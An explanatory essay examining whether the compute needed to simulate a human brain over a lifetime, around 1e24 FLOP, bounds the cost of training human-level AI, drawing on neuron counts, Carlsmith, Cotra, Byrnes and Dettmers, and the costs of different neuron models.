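# Brain simulation as an upper bound on the cost of training AI

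## The quantities being compared

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes use the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train a machine with human abilities. A brain that cannot talk or read at birth can do a skilled job thirty years later. The computation needed to simulate a brain over those years should therefore be enough, given the right program, to produce a machine that learns as well as a person does. The usual estimate is about 1e24 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). It depends on a few facts about the brain, some much better established than others, and on distinguishing two measures of computation that are easily confused.

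### Running a system and training it

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format like scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount of work, as kilometres measure distance. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, is a rate, like kilometres per hour. It measures how fast a machine computes or how fast a task requires it to compute. For scale, Carlsmith's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives figures for two machines of the time. The V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000, could perform up to about 1e14 FLOP/s. Fugaku, a supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, could perform about 4e17 FLOP/s.

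Besides doing arithmetic quickly, a computer has to store data and move it to the right place in time. Carlsmith suspects that storage and data movement are often the real bottleneck in brain modelling, but he sets the problem aside by assuming enough memory and bandwidth to keep the arithmetic units busy. A machine that reaches some FLOP/s figure on paper may therefore still fall short in practice.

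Sorting photographs shows the difference between training a neural network and running it. Rules for telling a cat from a dog are hard to write down. Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI* that developers instead train a neural network, a program full of adjustable internal connections, by feeding it a million labelled pictures. After each one, the program adjusts its connections so that it is more likely to get similar pictures right. Running the network means giving it a new photo after training and getting an answer. For the image classifier ResNet-152, Carlsmith cites about 1e10 FLOP to label an image and about 1e19 FLOP to train the network, a billion times as much.

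Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a system, and running compute is the FLOP/s needed to operate it afterwards. A ResNet-152 labeling ten photos a second would need about 1e11 FLOP/s. The two quantities are related because training mostly consists of running the system over and over. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, for example, trained on about 5 million games.

### Counting neurons

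Neurons are the brain cells that do most of the signalling. Each one can fire a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, which travels down a long fibre to junctions with other neurons. At these junctions, called synapses, the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The computation needed to simulate a brain depends on how many neurons and synapses it has and how often the neurons fire.

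For a long time, the standard estimate of the number of neurons in the human brain was 100 billion. *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (2016), a review of 150 years of cell counting, traces that belief back half a century, but its origin is obscure. In an informal 2007 survey described in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009), most of the senior neuroscientists asked thought the number was established, but none could name an original source for it. The closest thing to evidence came from adding up counts for separate parts of the brain. An older set of counts totaled about 85 billion, while more recent figures for the cortex and cerebellum raised the total above 120 billion.

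Neurons are packed more densely in some regions than in others, so a count from one small sample of tissue is a poor guide to the whole brain. Herculano-Houzel and the neuroscientist Roberto Lent got around this by destroying the tissue's structure. In the procedure described in Scientific American's *Know Your Neurons*, the researcher cuts the brain into regions, grinds up the tissue and dissolves it in detergent, which leaves a soup of free-floating cell nuclei. Every brain cell has exactly one nucleus, so the number of nuclei equals the number of cells. A fluorescent dye makes the nuclei visible, and a stain for a protein found in neurons distinguishes neurons from other cells. The researcher then multiplies the density of nuclei by the volume of liquid to get the total, as in a blood count.

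Their group used this method on the brains of four men aged 50 to 71 and in 2009 reported an average of 86 billion neurons and a nearly equal number of other cells. The number of neurons ranged from 78.8 to 95.4 billion across the four brains, according to BioNumbers, a database of biological quantities.

The average of 86.1 billion neurons comes from only four brains, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) calculated a 95% confidence interval for the true average of 86.1 ± 3.18 × 8.1/√4, or roughly 73 to 99 billion. He compared this with a later study from Lent's own group, which used the same method on five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, with an interval of about 61 to 73 billion. The two intervals barely touch. The four men's brains were heavier, and scaling the women's figure up in proportion would bring it to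 nearly 79 billion, but that correction is hard to justify because heavier brains did not have more neurons among the five women. Goriely also notes that some types of neuron lack the protein that the stain detects.

Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the original figure and stressed how hard it is to do this work on human brains after death, though he also recommended citing the numbers with caution. Counts from other primates also support the figure. Before studying humans, the group found that the number of neurons in primate brains rises almost in proportion to brain mass. Using that relationship, without human data, Herculano-Houzel calculates that a 1.5 kg primate brain should hold about 93 billion neurons, while a rodent brain of the same mass would hold only 12 billion. The human count is close to the primate prediction, although an error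 in the method could have affected both.

The dispute hardly matters for estimating the resources a simulation would need. 99 billion is only about 1.6 times 61 billion, while other inputs are uncertain by a factor of ten or by several orders of magnitude.

The location of the neurons matters more. On Herculano-Houzel's figures, about 69 billion of the 86 billion are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that makes up a tenth of its mass. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that people usually associate with human intelligence, makes up 82% of the mass but has only 16 billion neurons, so a simulation of the cortex alone would leave out about four in five neurons. *Small but Mighty*, a 2024 paper on misunderstandings about the cerebellum, gives a lower cerebellar count of over 50 billion, which is still more than twice its figure for the cortex. The cortical count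 is also uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review from the same year, lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and in each study individuals differed by a factor of two or more.

### Synapses and spikes

Synapses are too small and too numerous to count with anything like the soup method. The main direct count, *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001), used the brains of five young men. The researchers measured the volume of each region of the neocortex (the bulk of the cerebral cortex), sampled small blocks of it, stained the synapses and counted them under an electron microscope. Multiplying density by volume gave an average of 164 trillion synapses, or 1.64e14. To find out whether synapses disappear in the days between death and fixation, they kept the brains of a dog, a cow and three pigs in similar conditions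 for two days. Synapse density fell by 3.9%, which was not statistically significant.

That count covers the neocortex but not the cerebellum, and it is not the only estimate. AI Impacts, a group that researches AI forecasting, cites one estimate of 150 trillion cortical synapses and another of 60 trillion. It also notes that people often apply the commonly quoted figure of 7,000 synapses per neuron to the whole brain, though the figure describes the neocortex, which has roughly 20 billion neurons. Multiplying 7,000 by the whole brain's 86 billion neurons gives about 6e14 synapses, which may well be too high, because neurons in the cerebellum may not be as well connected. The customary range for the whole brain, 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, covers most of these possibilities.

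Firing rates are the least certain of the three quantities. Existing tools can record spikes from only a limited number of neurons at once, and methods that cover more of the brain, such as fMRI, have much lower resolution. So nobody has measured the average rate across a whole living human brain. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his longer study, Carlsmith (2020) considers an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second most plausible, and notes that many other estimates of the brain's computing power assume higher rates.

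Multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate gives between 1e13 and 1e15 spikes arriving at synapses in the brain each second. Converting that to FLOP/s requires deciding how many operations to count for each arrival and what else in the cell needs computing. Carlsmith tried several methods and concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

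### The standard sum

A year has about 3.15e7 seconds, so thirty years come to about 9.5e8, which people round to 1e9. The calculation is then

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 s = 1e24 FLOP.

This is the lifetime compute of a brain in the standard case. Fugaku, running at peak speed with no losses, would take about a month to perform it, and a single V100 would take more than three hundred years.

Almost all the uncertainty comes from the first factor. Stopping at twenty years instead of thirty reduces the total by only a third. Replacing 1e15 FLOP/s with 1e13 lowers the total to 1e22, and replacing it with 1e17 raises it to 1e26. Both rates are within the range Carlsmith finds plausible for neurons' signalling and learning. He thinks the brain probably does not require as much as 1e21 FLOP/s, which would raise the total to 1e30.

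Developers usually train an image classifier before they run it, whereas a brain learns while it runs. The multiplication therefore also assumes that the rate covers learning as well as moment-to-moment signalling. Carlsmith intends his budget to cover both, but he names learning as a significant source of uncertainty in it.

### From hardware to learning

Early comparisons between brains and computers estimated only the first factor, the brain's calculations per second. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, began with the retina, the sheet of neural tissue at the back of the eye. He assumed that its job is to detect edges and motion, and judged that a computer could do that with about 1e9 calculations per second. According to Carlsmith, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain by mass, volume, neuron count or several other measures multiplies this figure by 1e3 to 1e6, which gives 1e12 to 1e15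 calculations per second. He adds that the retina does much more than Moravec supposed, such as anticipating motion.

Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil both used figures of this kind to estimate when computers would catch up with the brain. According to Dettmers (2015), Kurzweil predicted hardware with the brain's computing power for 2020 and the first AI at human level or above for 2030. He allowed the decade between for software, which he thought people could develop only once they had fast machines to work on. Moravec argued that computer power determined how fast AI progressed. Both considered software, but neither could express its difficulty in the same units as the hardware. By 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer was several hundred times faster than 1e15 FLOP/s, but nobody had a program that would make it do what a brain does.

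In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computation needed to simulate a brain at different levels of detail, from simplified neurons down to individual molecules. Carlsmith's 2020 study instead estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's performance by any method, including those that don't simulate neurons.

In the same year his colleague Ajeya Cotra extended the calculation from one second to a lifetime. Her draft report, as summarised by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, tries to forecast when developers could afford to train a model with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. One of her six hypotheses, the lifetime anchor, bases the training compute for such a model on the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32, which is almost exactly 1e9 seconds. Epoch AI reports a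 figure of about 1e27 FLOP for this hypothesis. That is well above the brain's computation per second multiplied by 1e9, probably because Cotra allows for machines that learn less efficiently than people.

Switching from a rate of computation to a total gave forecasters a partial answer to the objection about software. As Carlsmith puts it, training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write, so a forecast that includes training covers part of what it takes to produce the program. Training quickly also requires far more hardware. On the standard figures, a computer running at exactly 1e15 FLOP/s could keep up with a brain but would take thirty years to train one, so a developer who wanted the result in three months would need more than a hundred such computers. The developer would also need a learning procedure as good as an infant brain's. Finding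 one is a smaller task than programming an adult's skills by hand, but the estimate doesn't include it.

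## The argument, and the kind of bound it gives

Written out in steps, the argument from lifetime compute has five premises:

1. A human brain reaches adult competence within one lifetime.
2. A simulation of a brain, detailed enough to learn as a brain does, would reach the same competence from a comparable starting state and comparable experience.
3. The simulation costs R FLOP for each second of simulated life.
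4. The lifetime lasts T seconds.
5. Specifying the starting state costs little next to the rest.

If all five hold, there is some program that a developer could train to adult human competence using at most R × T FLOP. With the standard values of 1e15 for R and 1e9 for T, that comes to 1e24 FLOP.

T counts seconds in the life of the simulated brain. Byrnes (2021) points out in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* that a faster simulation gets through the same experience in less real time but uses the same total FLOP. If the simulation needs more computation at some ages than at others, R should be the highest rate. The product is then somewhat too large, but it is still an upper bound.

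Premise 1 is a matter of everyday observation, although people can disagree about which adult skills should count. The argument depends mostly on premise 2. This premise requires a simulation that learns and grows up to be a competent adult, but not a copy of any particular person, so its neurons need not fire at the same moments as those in a real brain. The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers complained in 2015 that people who simulate brains are satisfied if the simulated synapses and activity have the same statistical distribution as the real ones, whether or not the activity represents anything, such as a remembered object. A simulation of that kind would not satisfy premise 2, however many neurons it had. The relevant evidence comes from research on how synapses change during learning, and from any simulation that acquires a skill.

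Premises 3 and 4 are questions of measurement. We can check R against the large simulations that people have already run. T depends on how long children take to learn what adults know and how much of that time they need.

Premise 5 is about what a brain has before it learns anything. A newborn's brain already has a great deal of structure, which took evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce. The genome limits how complicated this inherited design can be. If finding a suitable starting state took S FLOP, the upper bound would be R × T + S, and S could be much larger than R × T.

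### Five claims that go by the name of a bound

The premises establish only that R × T is a ceiling on the compute needed by the most efficient possible program. R × T could also be read as a ceiling on the compute needed with known methods, a floor, a central estimate, or a ceiling on the price in money, but the premises don't establish any of these.

A working brain simulation is one of the programs that a developer could train to human competence. The cheapest of these programs, which may be one nobody has thought of, therefore costs no more than the simulation does. Similarly, someone who has driven between two towns in 300 miles knows that the shortest route is at most 300 miles, even if they don't know which route it is. A claim that some program could do the job within a given budget is a sufficiency bound.

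R × T is a ceiling on the computation needed with known methods only if someone can write the simulation, and at present nobody knows the brain's learning procedure in enough detail to do so. An exchange over Ajeya Cotra's lifetime anchor shows why this matters. As Byrnes reports it, Cotra noted that 1e24 FLOP would have cost about $10 million in 2019, and that DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar, the largest training run of that year, had already used about 1e23. If so little computation were enough for an AI that would transform the economy, some rich company could already have built one. None had, and she counted this as major evidence against the hypothesis. Byrnes replied that people can't use an algorithm that doesn't exist yet. Both points seem right to the extent that they concern different claims. The absence of such an AI in 2020 was good evidence that the methods of 2020 could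 not produce one for 1e24 FLOP, but much weaker evidence about how little computation would be enough for the most efficient program anyone might ever write.

Some authors use the human lifetime as a lower bound instead. In *Biological bounds on requirements for human-level AI*, Stein-Perlman argues that training a human-level model takes at least the inputs that a person uses between babyhood and adulthood, assuming that artificial learning algorithms are less efficient than natural ones. The essay's upper bounds come from evolution and the genome. Evolution found human intelligence by blind search, so training should take at most what evolution used, provided that people can search at least as well and that evolution didn't get lucky. The brain's learning algorithm also can't be more complex than the genome, so training takes at most the resources needed to find an algorithm of that complexity,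 plus one lifetime of learning. Stein-Perlman adds that knowing a fairly simple algorithm exists tells us almost nothing about how hard it is to find.

So the computation a brain does in a human lifetime can be a lower or an upper bound, depending on what one assumes about the efficiency of machines. The lower bound is a very strong claim if it covers every possible program, because it would mean that no one could ever write a program that learns with less computation than a brain. It is easier to believe as a forecast about the methods developers will have when they first succeed.

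Chess gives a reason to doubt the stronger version, because people once expected it to draw on the whole of a player's intelligence, and a small program turned out to be enough. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who said in 2018 that a brain much smaller than an insect's is enough to play chess far better than a human. In a rough check, Byrnes found that a chess program in the style of DeepMind's AlphaZero probably has fewer than 50 million adjustable connections, while a honey bee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses. The comparison covers the size of the finished player but not the computation needed to train it, and chess may be unusually well suited to machines. Christiano thought that science makes better use of human brains than chess does, though he was unsure by how much.

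To turn R × T into a central estimate, we need a view about how much compute the first successful program will use compared with a simulation. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplies the simulation's 1e24 FLOP by a factor centred on 1,000, which gives a median of about 1e27. Byrnes expects a factor well below 1 once people have had a few years to improve the algorithm. In the 2023 essay he suggests dividing the running compute by perhaps 100, but says he gives no justification for the number. Applied to training over the same lifetime, his factor would reduce 1e24 to 1e22. Both estimates start from the same simulation, so the gap of five orders of magnitude between them comes mostly from the factor rather than the five premises.

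An upper bound on the price also depends on the hardware. In a 2021 essay, Byrnes assumed a machine that performs 5e9 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, 1e15 FLOP/s takes 200 kilowatts, or about $20 an hour in electricity, which comes to a little over $5 million over thirty years. A commenter pointed out that an Nvidia A100, a chip made for AI, can do about 1e15 simple operations per second on 250 watts, which would cut the electricity bill for the same amount of computation to under $7,000. Byrnes had taken his figure from a list of supercomputers, and he agreed that the AI chip was the better basis for the estimate.

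The price also depends on whether the chip can do useful work at close to its advertised speed. Byrnes thinks that 1e14 FLOP/s is more than enough to run a human-level AI, and notes that this is close to what one Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, can deliver. Jacob Cannell, who has written his own forecasts based on brains and hardware, objected in the comments to Byrnes's 2023 essay that the card reaches that speed only when it multiplies dense tables of numbers. The brain's connections are sparse, so most entries would be zeros, and Cannell argued that computing them all would raise the demand to about 1e17 FLOP/s. He also calculated that a single model with 1e14 synapses would need about a hundred of these cards just to fetch its synapse values from memory fast enough. Byrnes answered that the knowledge in a brain would probably compress into far less memory than the number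 of synapses suggests.

### Why a simulation should cost more than the job requires

The upper bound holds even if no program needs less compute than the simulation. Byrnes thinks this is very unlikely and gives three examples to explain why.

The first involves multiplying two numbers on a laptop. The laptop's processor can do this directly in a few clock cycles. It could also simulate the chip inside a pocket calculator, tracking how thousands of transistors, wires and capacitors affect one another, and have the simulated chip do the multiplication. This would give the same answer but take orders of magnitude more work. Byrnes thinks simulating neurons in order to run the brain's learning algorithm is like simulating the calculator.

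The analogy depends on knowing what the calculator computes. People understood multiplication before anyone built a calculator, so a programmer can write code that multiplies without simulating the chip. Someone who had the chip but had never heard of multiplication could get correct products by simulating the transistors, but would have no shorter method until they worked out how the outputs relate to the inputs. Researchers are closer to this position with the brain, because they know some of what its parts do but have no independent description of the whole calculation.

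Byrnes's second example, which is closer to biology, involves central pattern generators, groups of neurons that produce rhythmic activity. He imagines one made of 30 neurons that passes a wave of activity round a loop forever, and supposes that an intelligent system needs that rhythm. A simulation would compute all 30 neurons and their connections at every step. A programmer who understood the circuit could replace it with a single line, y = sin(ωt + φ), where ω sets the speed of the rhythm and φ its starting point. The brain needs a circuit to produce the rhythm because neurons can't compute a sine directly.

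Using the sine also requires knowing that the rest of the brain uses only the circuit's rhythm. If the circuit also changed its timing in response to other signals, or if its small irregularities affected learning elsewhere, the sine would leave out something that mattered. Some parts of the brain may be hard to simplify in this way. *The human brain is far more complex than AI researchers imagine*, an opinion piece in ITPro, reports that a group at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem trained an artificial neural network to imitate one simulated biological neuron and found that this took five to eight layers. That is a good reason not to assume that every biological mechanism can be reduced to a one-line formula. It doesn't show that intelligence needs the full behaviour of each neuron, because the network's task was to copy the neuron, and a useful program might need only some of what the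 neuron does.

The third example is something people have actually done. An emulator is a program that makes one computer behave like another, in this case a PC like the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990. Byrnes, citing a 2011 article in Ars Technica, says that the console ran at about 3 megahertz, or 3 million clock cycles per second. One programmer struggled to make an emulator that was faithful in every detail run at full speed on a 3 gigahertz PC, which had a thousand times the console's clock speed. In the 1990s, less exact emulators had run the same games well enough on 25 megahertz PCs. Judged by clock speed alone, exactness raised the requirement by a factor of about 120. The true factor is probably higher, since a modern processor gets more done in each cycle. Byrnes also mentions an emulator that simulates every transistor in very old games. In 2011 it couldn't run Pong,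 a game from 1972, at normal speed even on the fastest computer available.

The emulators that needed less computing power did have faults. mGBA (2017), the website of another emulator project, describes ZSNES, a well-known inexact emulator, as wildly inaccurate. Most popular games ran nearly perfectly on it, but a few edge cases failed completely. Byrnes notes that such emulators generally needed patches for particular games. They were still good enough for most players, and the argument about brains likewise requires only a machine that is good enough.

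Programmers could take the shortcuts because they could test them. They knew roughly what the console did, and when they left out a detail, they could load a game and see whether it still worked. Near, who wrote the highly accurate emulator bsnes, explained that a thousand people could play through every game ever released without proving that no bugs remained, because some event might never have come up. Near used "100% compatibility" to mean that several people had tested every commercially released game and that every bug they found had been fixed. Testing a simulated brain this way would mean raising it, so someone who left out a mechanism might have to wait through years of simulated childhood to find out whether learning had suffered.

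Together the three examples make it likely that some program needs much less compute than the simulation. They don't show how much less, and in each example whoever made the saving already understood what the original machine was doing. In the 2021 essay, Byrnes explicitly assumes that human intelligence has at its core a learning algorithm that people can understand, that nobody knows yet how it works, and that somebody will eventually find out. Without that last assumption, his argument for needing less compute than the simulation fails, but the simulation still gives an upper bound.

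### Whether machines will beat the brain's efficiency or trail it

Byrnes describes two schools of thought about how far the resources needed for human-level AI will eventually be from the brain's. Both accept the brain as an upper bound.

The first school holds that machines will eventually be far more efficient than brains. Evolution selects for immediate advantage, and it hardly selected at all for the work people most want from AI, such as writing code and inventing technology. Humans have evolved very little since science began, so the brain is unlikely to have the best possible design for doing science.

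The second school expects machines to remain much less efficient than brains for a long time. Its members think that evolution has given the brain many finely tuned mechanisms, somewhat as if a learning algorithm had trained on millions of lifetimes instead of one, and that programmers would have to reproduce all that design work in code.

Dettmers makes a strong case for the second view. The brain needs a great deal of energy, so natural selection should act on it more strongly than on any other organ. He says that the number of neurons in each animal's brain is almost exactly the number that its diet can support, and that humans could support more only because cooking let them get more energy from food. The brain also contains many hundreds of types of neuron. Some of its circuits recur in species whose common ancestor lived hundreds of millions of years ago, which he takes as a sign that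 they are the best available for their tasks. He thinks it naive to expect a simple, uniform design to do as well when nobody understands how the brain learns. He accepts that an AI needn't reproduce every detail of the brain, just as aeroplanes fly without copying birds, but he asks which details can be left out.

This is good evidence that the brain uses energy efficiently, but it is less clear what it implies about FLOP. The brain evolved to save energy, and it is made of living cells that have to grow, repair themselves and send signals slowly. A design could be close to the best possible under those conditions, and simulating it could still take more arithmetic than a computer needs to do the same tasks. Byrnes thinks the cerebellum, which has most of the brain's neurons, is largely a workaround for slow signals between neurons. Chips are about seven orders of magnitude faster than neurons,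 so they may not need this workaround. If he is right, a faithful simulation would use a lot of computation to solve a problem that computers don't have. His view is contentious, however. Dettmers considers the cerebellum crucial to abstract thought and attributes nearly all of the brain's computation to it.

Byrnes doesn't fully belong to either school. He accepts that the brain has some fine-tuning, but thinks a small team of programmers could work out enough of it by trial and error. He is unimpressed by most proposals for designs better than the brain's, and thinks that dropping functions an AI could do without, such as the sense of smell, would save perhaps a factor of two. He hopes for larger savings from running the same algorithm on hardware that works differently.

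Byrnes disagrees with Cotra partly because he thinks she counts the same inefficiency twice. She multiplied the simulation cost by 1,000 partly because Christiano had compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the artificial versions tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. Byrnes objects that the simulation cost already includes this kind of inefficiency. With his original figure of 200 kilowatts, a simulated brain uses 10,000 times as much power as a real one, which runs on about 20 watts. Multiplying by another 1,000 would bring the total to 200 megawatts.

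That objection works against the comparison with other technologies. Cotra's separate reason was that many AI models already need orders of magnitude more data than a person takes in over a lifetime. The compute estimate for simulation doesn't include a penalty for inefficient learning, since a simulated brain would by definition learn as quickly as a real one. Byrnes avoids this penalty only by assuming that developers will find an algorithm that learns like the brain's. So the dispute over the factor of 1,000 is largely about whether they will find one.

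Byrnes and Cannell compared the brain's computation with that of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Byrnes supposed that a tenth of the cortex does the sort of work GPT-3 does and that a thought lasts 0.3 seconds. At 1e14 FLOP/s for the whole cortex, a thought then requires about 3e12 FLOP, ten times his estimate for one learning step of GPT-3. Cannell's estimate for GPT-3 was somewhat higher, and he considered the two roughly equal, given the uncertainties. He estimated that training takes the brain much less computation, with 1e21 to 1e22 FLOP for the language areas of the cortex over a lifetime, against 3e23 for GPT-3, which was also trained on nearly a thousand times as much language. These are rough guesses, and equating a thought with one step of a language model is doubtful. If they are anywhere near right, GPT-3 needed about as much computation as the brain to run and much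 more to learn, which neither school would have predicted exactly.

### Why an expensive simulation doesn't make AI infeasible

In his 2015 essay, Dettmers estimated that the brain performs about 1e21 FLOP/s, a million times the standard value of R, and argued from this that machines of human ability were a long way off. He called the figure a lower bound because his model left out many processes he considered important, such as gene regulation inside neurons and the activity of glia, the brain's other main type of cell.

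If Dettmers was right that no adequate simulation could run on less, the lifetime ceiling would rise to at least 1e30 FLOP and be less useful to forecasters. The most efficient program would still need the same amount of compute, since that amount never depended on the simulation. Dettmers estimated a lower bound on the compute needed for one method, but to show that human-level AI is infeasible he would need a lower bound for every method. By his reasoning, someone who had tried to simulate Pong transistor by transistor in 2011 could have concluded that computers weren't yet fast enough to run Pong.

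Dettmers was aware of the gap and tried to close it with his argument about evolution. If natural selection has already found the best algorithm, no other method will need much less computation. His conclusion is therefore as uncertain as the claim about evolution, which has no direct evidence behind it when applied to arithmetic on chips. Dettmers also complained that the opposite claim, that people will find better algorithms than the brain's, is unfalsifiable because only success could settle it. He has a point, but a single program that needed little enough computation would undermine his own claim, and no measurement of the brain could confirm it.

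Dettmers still thinks human-level AI is out of reach, but his case now depends mainly on hardware. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) he argues that moving data around a chip has become the main obstacle to faster computing, that graphics chips stopped improving much in performance for their cost around 2018, and that developers had one or perhaps two years left to make models larger before it became physically infeasible. An argument of this kind can succeed or fail regardless of how much computation a brain simulation needs. It would still need some estimate of how much computation human-level AI requires, and a simulation can only give an upper bound.

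## How much biological detail a learning simulation needs

The standard estimate of the brain's computation is 1e15 FLOP/s, while Dettmers's is 1e21 FLOP/s. The gap comes mostly from how much of a neuron's inner workings each estimate includes. Researchers know roughly how much compute it takes to simulate neurons at different levels of detail, but no experiment has yet established which level a simulation needs in order to learn as a child does.

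### From point neurons to molecules

The simplest neuron model in wide use, called leaky integrate-and-fire, treats the cell as a single point. The cell's membrane stores electric charge and slowly leaks it, so incoming signals push the voltage up and it drifts back down between them. One equation describes this:

τ du/dt = (u₀ − u) + kI

Here u is the voltage, u₀ its resting value, I the incoming current, k the membrane's resistance and τ a measure of how long the charge takes to leak away. When u reaches a threshold, the model registers a spike and resets the voltage. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), estimates that the model takes 4 to 40 FLOP per neuron per simulated millisecond. For 86 billion neurons, that is 3.4e14 to 3.4e15 FLOP/s, excluding synapses. The model leaves out some things real neurons do, such as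 firing in bursts or changing their threshold.

The Izhikevich model adds a second variable for how the cell recovers after activity. By adjusting four parameters, a modeller can make the simulated cell fire regularly, in bursts or in rapid chatter. The model needs 10 to 40 FLOP per millisecond when run in coarse time steps, but hundreds or thousands when researchers want more accuracy, and its behaviour can change with the length of the step. The compute a simulation needs therefore depends on its time step as well as its equations.

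Neither model represents what makes a real neuron spike. That is the work of ion channels, protein pores in the membrane that let charged atoms through. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described their effect in 1952, after experiments on the giant axon (the long fibre that carries spikes) of the squid. Their model adds up the currents:

C dV/dt = I − I_Na − I_K − I_leak

V is the voltage, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and the three subtracted currents are sodium, potassium and a general leak. The sodium and potassium currents pass through gates that open and close at rates depending on the voltage, and the simulation has to track them all. The simulation takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand FLOP per millisecond and reproduces the shape and timing of real spikes.

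A real neuron also has a shape, and the voltage can differ between branches of its dendrites, the fibres that receive most of its synapses. Multi-compartment models divide the cell into pieces, each with its own ion channels, and compute the current flowing between neighbouring pieces. In these models, a dendrite can produce a local spike or respond only when two inputs arrive together. Zanichelli and colleagues, citing Carlsmith, say that two to five compartments may often be enough to capture how the dendrites and the cell body interact. Some models use thousands, and the computation required rises in proportion to the number of compartments.

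At the finest level, molecular dynamics programs follow individual atoms. These simulations usually cover picoseconds or nanoseconds (trillionths or billionths of a second). Even high-performance machines reach only a few microseconds, but an ion channel can take milliseconds to open. Zanichelli and colleagues think it is currently unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for long enough to see it function. They expect atomic simulations to help indirectly, by supplying data for simpler models.

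These different levels of detail explain the range of estimates in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, which Zanichelli and colleagues report as 1e15 to 1e30 FLOP/s for simulating a human brain. Evidence about how much detail is needed would narrow that range far more than better counts of neurons and synapses. If each compartment takes about 700 FLOP per millisecond, simulating every neuron in the brain with a thousand compartments takes about 6e19 FLOP/s. The top ten orders of magnitude are then relevant only if a learning brain depends on chemistry that can't be summarised in an electrical model.

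### Two reference scenarios

A simulation also needs a model of synapses. In the simplest, each arriving spike makes the receiving neuron's input jump by a fixed amount. A more realistic model describes the response over time with an alpha function, a curve that rises and then decays. The Tsodyks-Markram model adds short-term plasticity, a change in synaptic strength that lasts from milliseconds to seconds. In this model, each synapse has a pool of resources that spikes use up and that refills during periods without spikes, so a recently active synapse has less effect.

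Zanichelli and colleagues combine these parts into two scenarios. The simplified one has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and alpha-function synapses. The moderately complex one has Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with five compartments each, joined by Tsodyks-Markram synapses. They warn that the second is still far from fully realistic, because a highly detailed model could need hundreds of compartments per neuron and both scenarios omit glia and neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond).

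The data published with their report allow 3.45e6 FLOP/s for each five-compartment neuron and 8e4 FLOP/s for each Tsodyks-Markram synapse. A 2026 analysis of brain emulation multiplied these figures by 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses:

8.6e10 × 3.45e6 ≈ 3.0e17 FLOP/s for the neurons

1.7e14 × 8e4 ≈ 1.4e19 FLOP/s for the synapses

The total is about 1.4e19 FLOP/s, and synapses account for 98% of it.

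This agrees fairly well with the other figures available. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website for a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), gives about 1e19 FLOP/s for a human-scale simulation. The neuron figure works out to 690 FLOP per millisecond for each compartment, which is within the range for a Hodgkin-Huxley model. The mouse estimate fits less well. The website's synapse density and brain volume imply roughly 2e11 synapses, which would need about 1.7e16 FLOP/s at the same FLOP/s per synapse, but the website gives only 5e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s. For a given choice of model, these estimates are probably accurate to within a factor of a few.

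The number of synapses adds to the uncertainty. The figure of 170 trillion is close to the direct count for the neocortex alone, and estimates for the whole brain usually range up to 1e15. With 1e15 synapses, the total would be about 8e19 FLOP/s.

### Updating synapses only when a spike arrives

The 1.4e19 figure is for a clock-driven simulation, which updates every neuron and synapse at a fixed interval, typically 0.1 milliseconds. At that interval, a synapse gets 10,000 updates a second, although it may receive only one spike in that time. Even if each update took a single operation, 170 trillion synapses would need 1.7e18 FLOP/s, and nearly all of those operations would update synapses that had received no spike since the last update.

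An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. Between spikes, the variables in the Tsodyks-Markram model return exponentially towards their resting values, so the program can calculate their values after any interval with a formula. Applying the formula to three variables and adding the effect of the new spike takes about 100 FLOP. If spikes arrive once a second, each synapse needs 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000, and all the synapses together need 1.7e16 FLOP/s. The neurons still need 3.0e17 FLOP/s, because the variables in the Hodgkin-Huxley equations change continuously and have no such formula. The total falls to about 3.2e17 FLOP/s.

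The 2026 analysis gives a range of about 3e17 to 1e18. The higher values are mainly there because graphics chips handle this work inefficiently, since the synapses that a spike reaches are scattered across memory. This wastes machine time without adding arithmetic, so a plain count of operations stays near the bottom of the range. The analysis also doubles the requirement to account for long-term plasticity and halves it for using less precise numbers, so the two adjustments cancel out.

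Zanichelli and colleagues are more optimistic, writing that event-driven updating reduces the requirement by several orders of magnitude for every species they considered, even with five-compartment neurons. Their data don't seem to support this for the human brain. The neurons alone require 3.0e17 FLOP/s no matter how little computation the synapses need, so the total can fall by a factor of 46 at most. They also caution that the savings shrink in densely connected networks with many spikes, where managing the events adds its own overhead.

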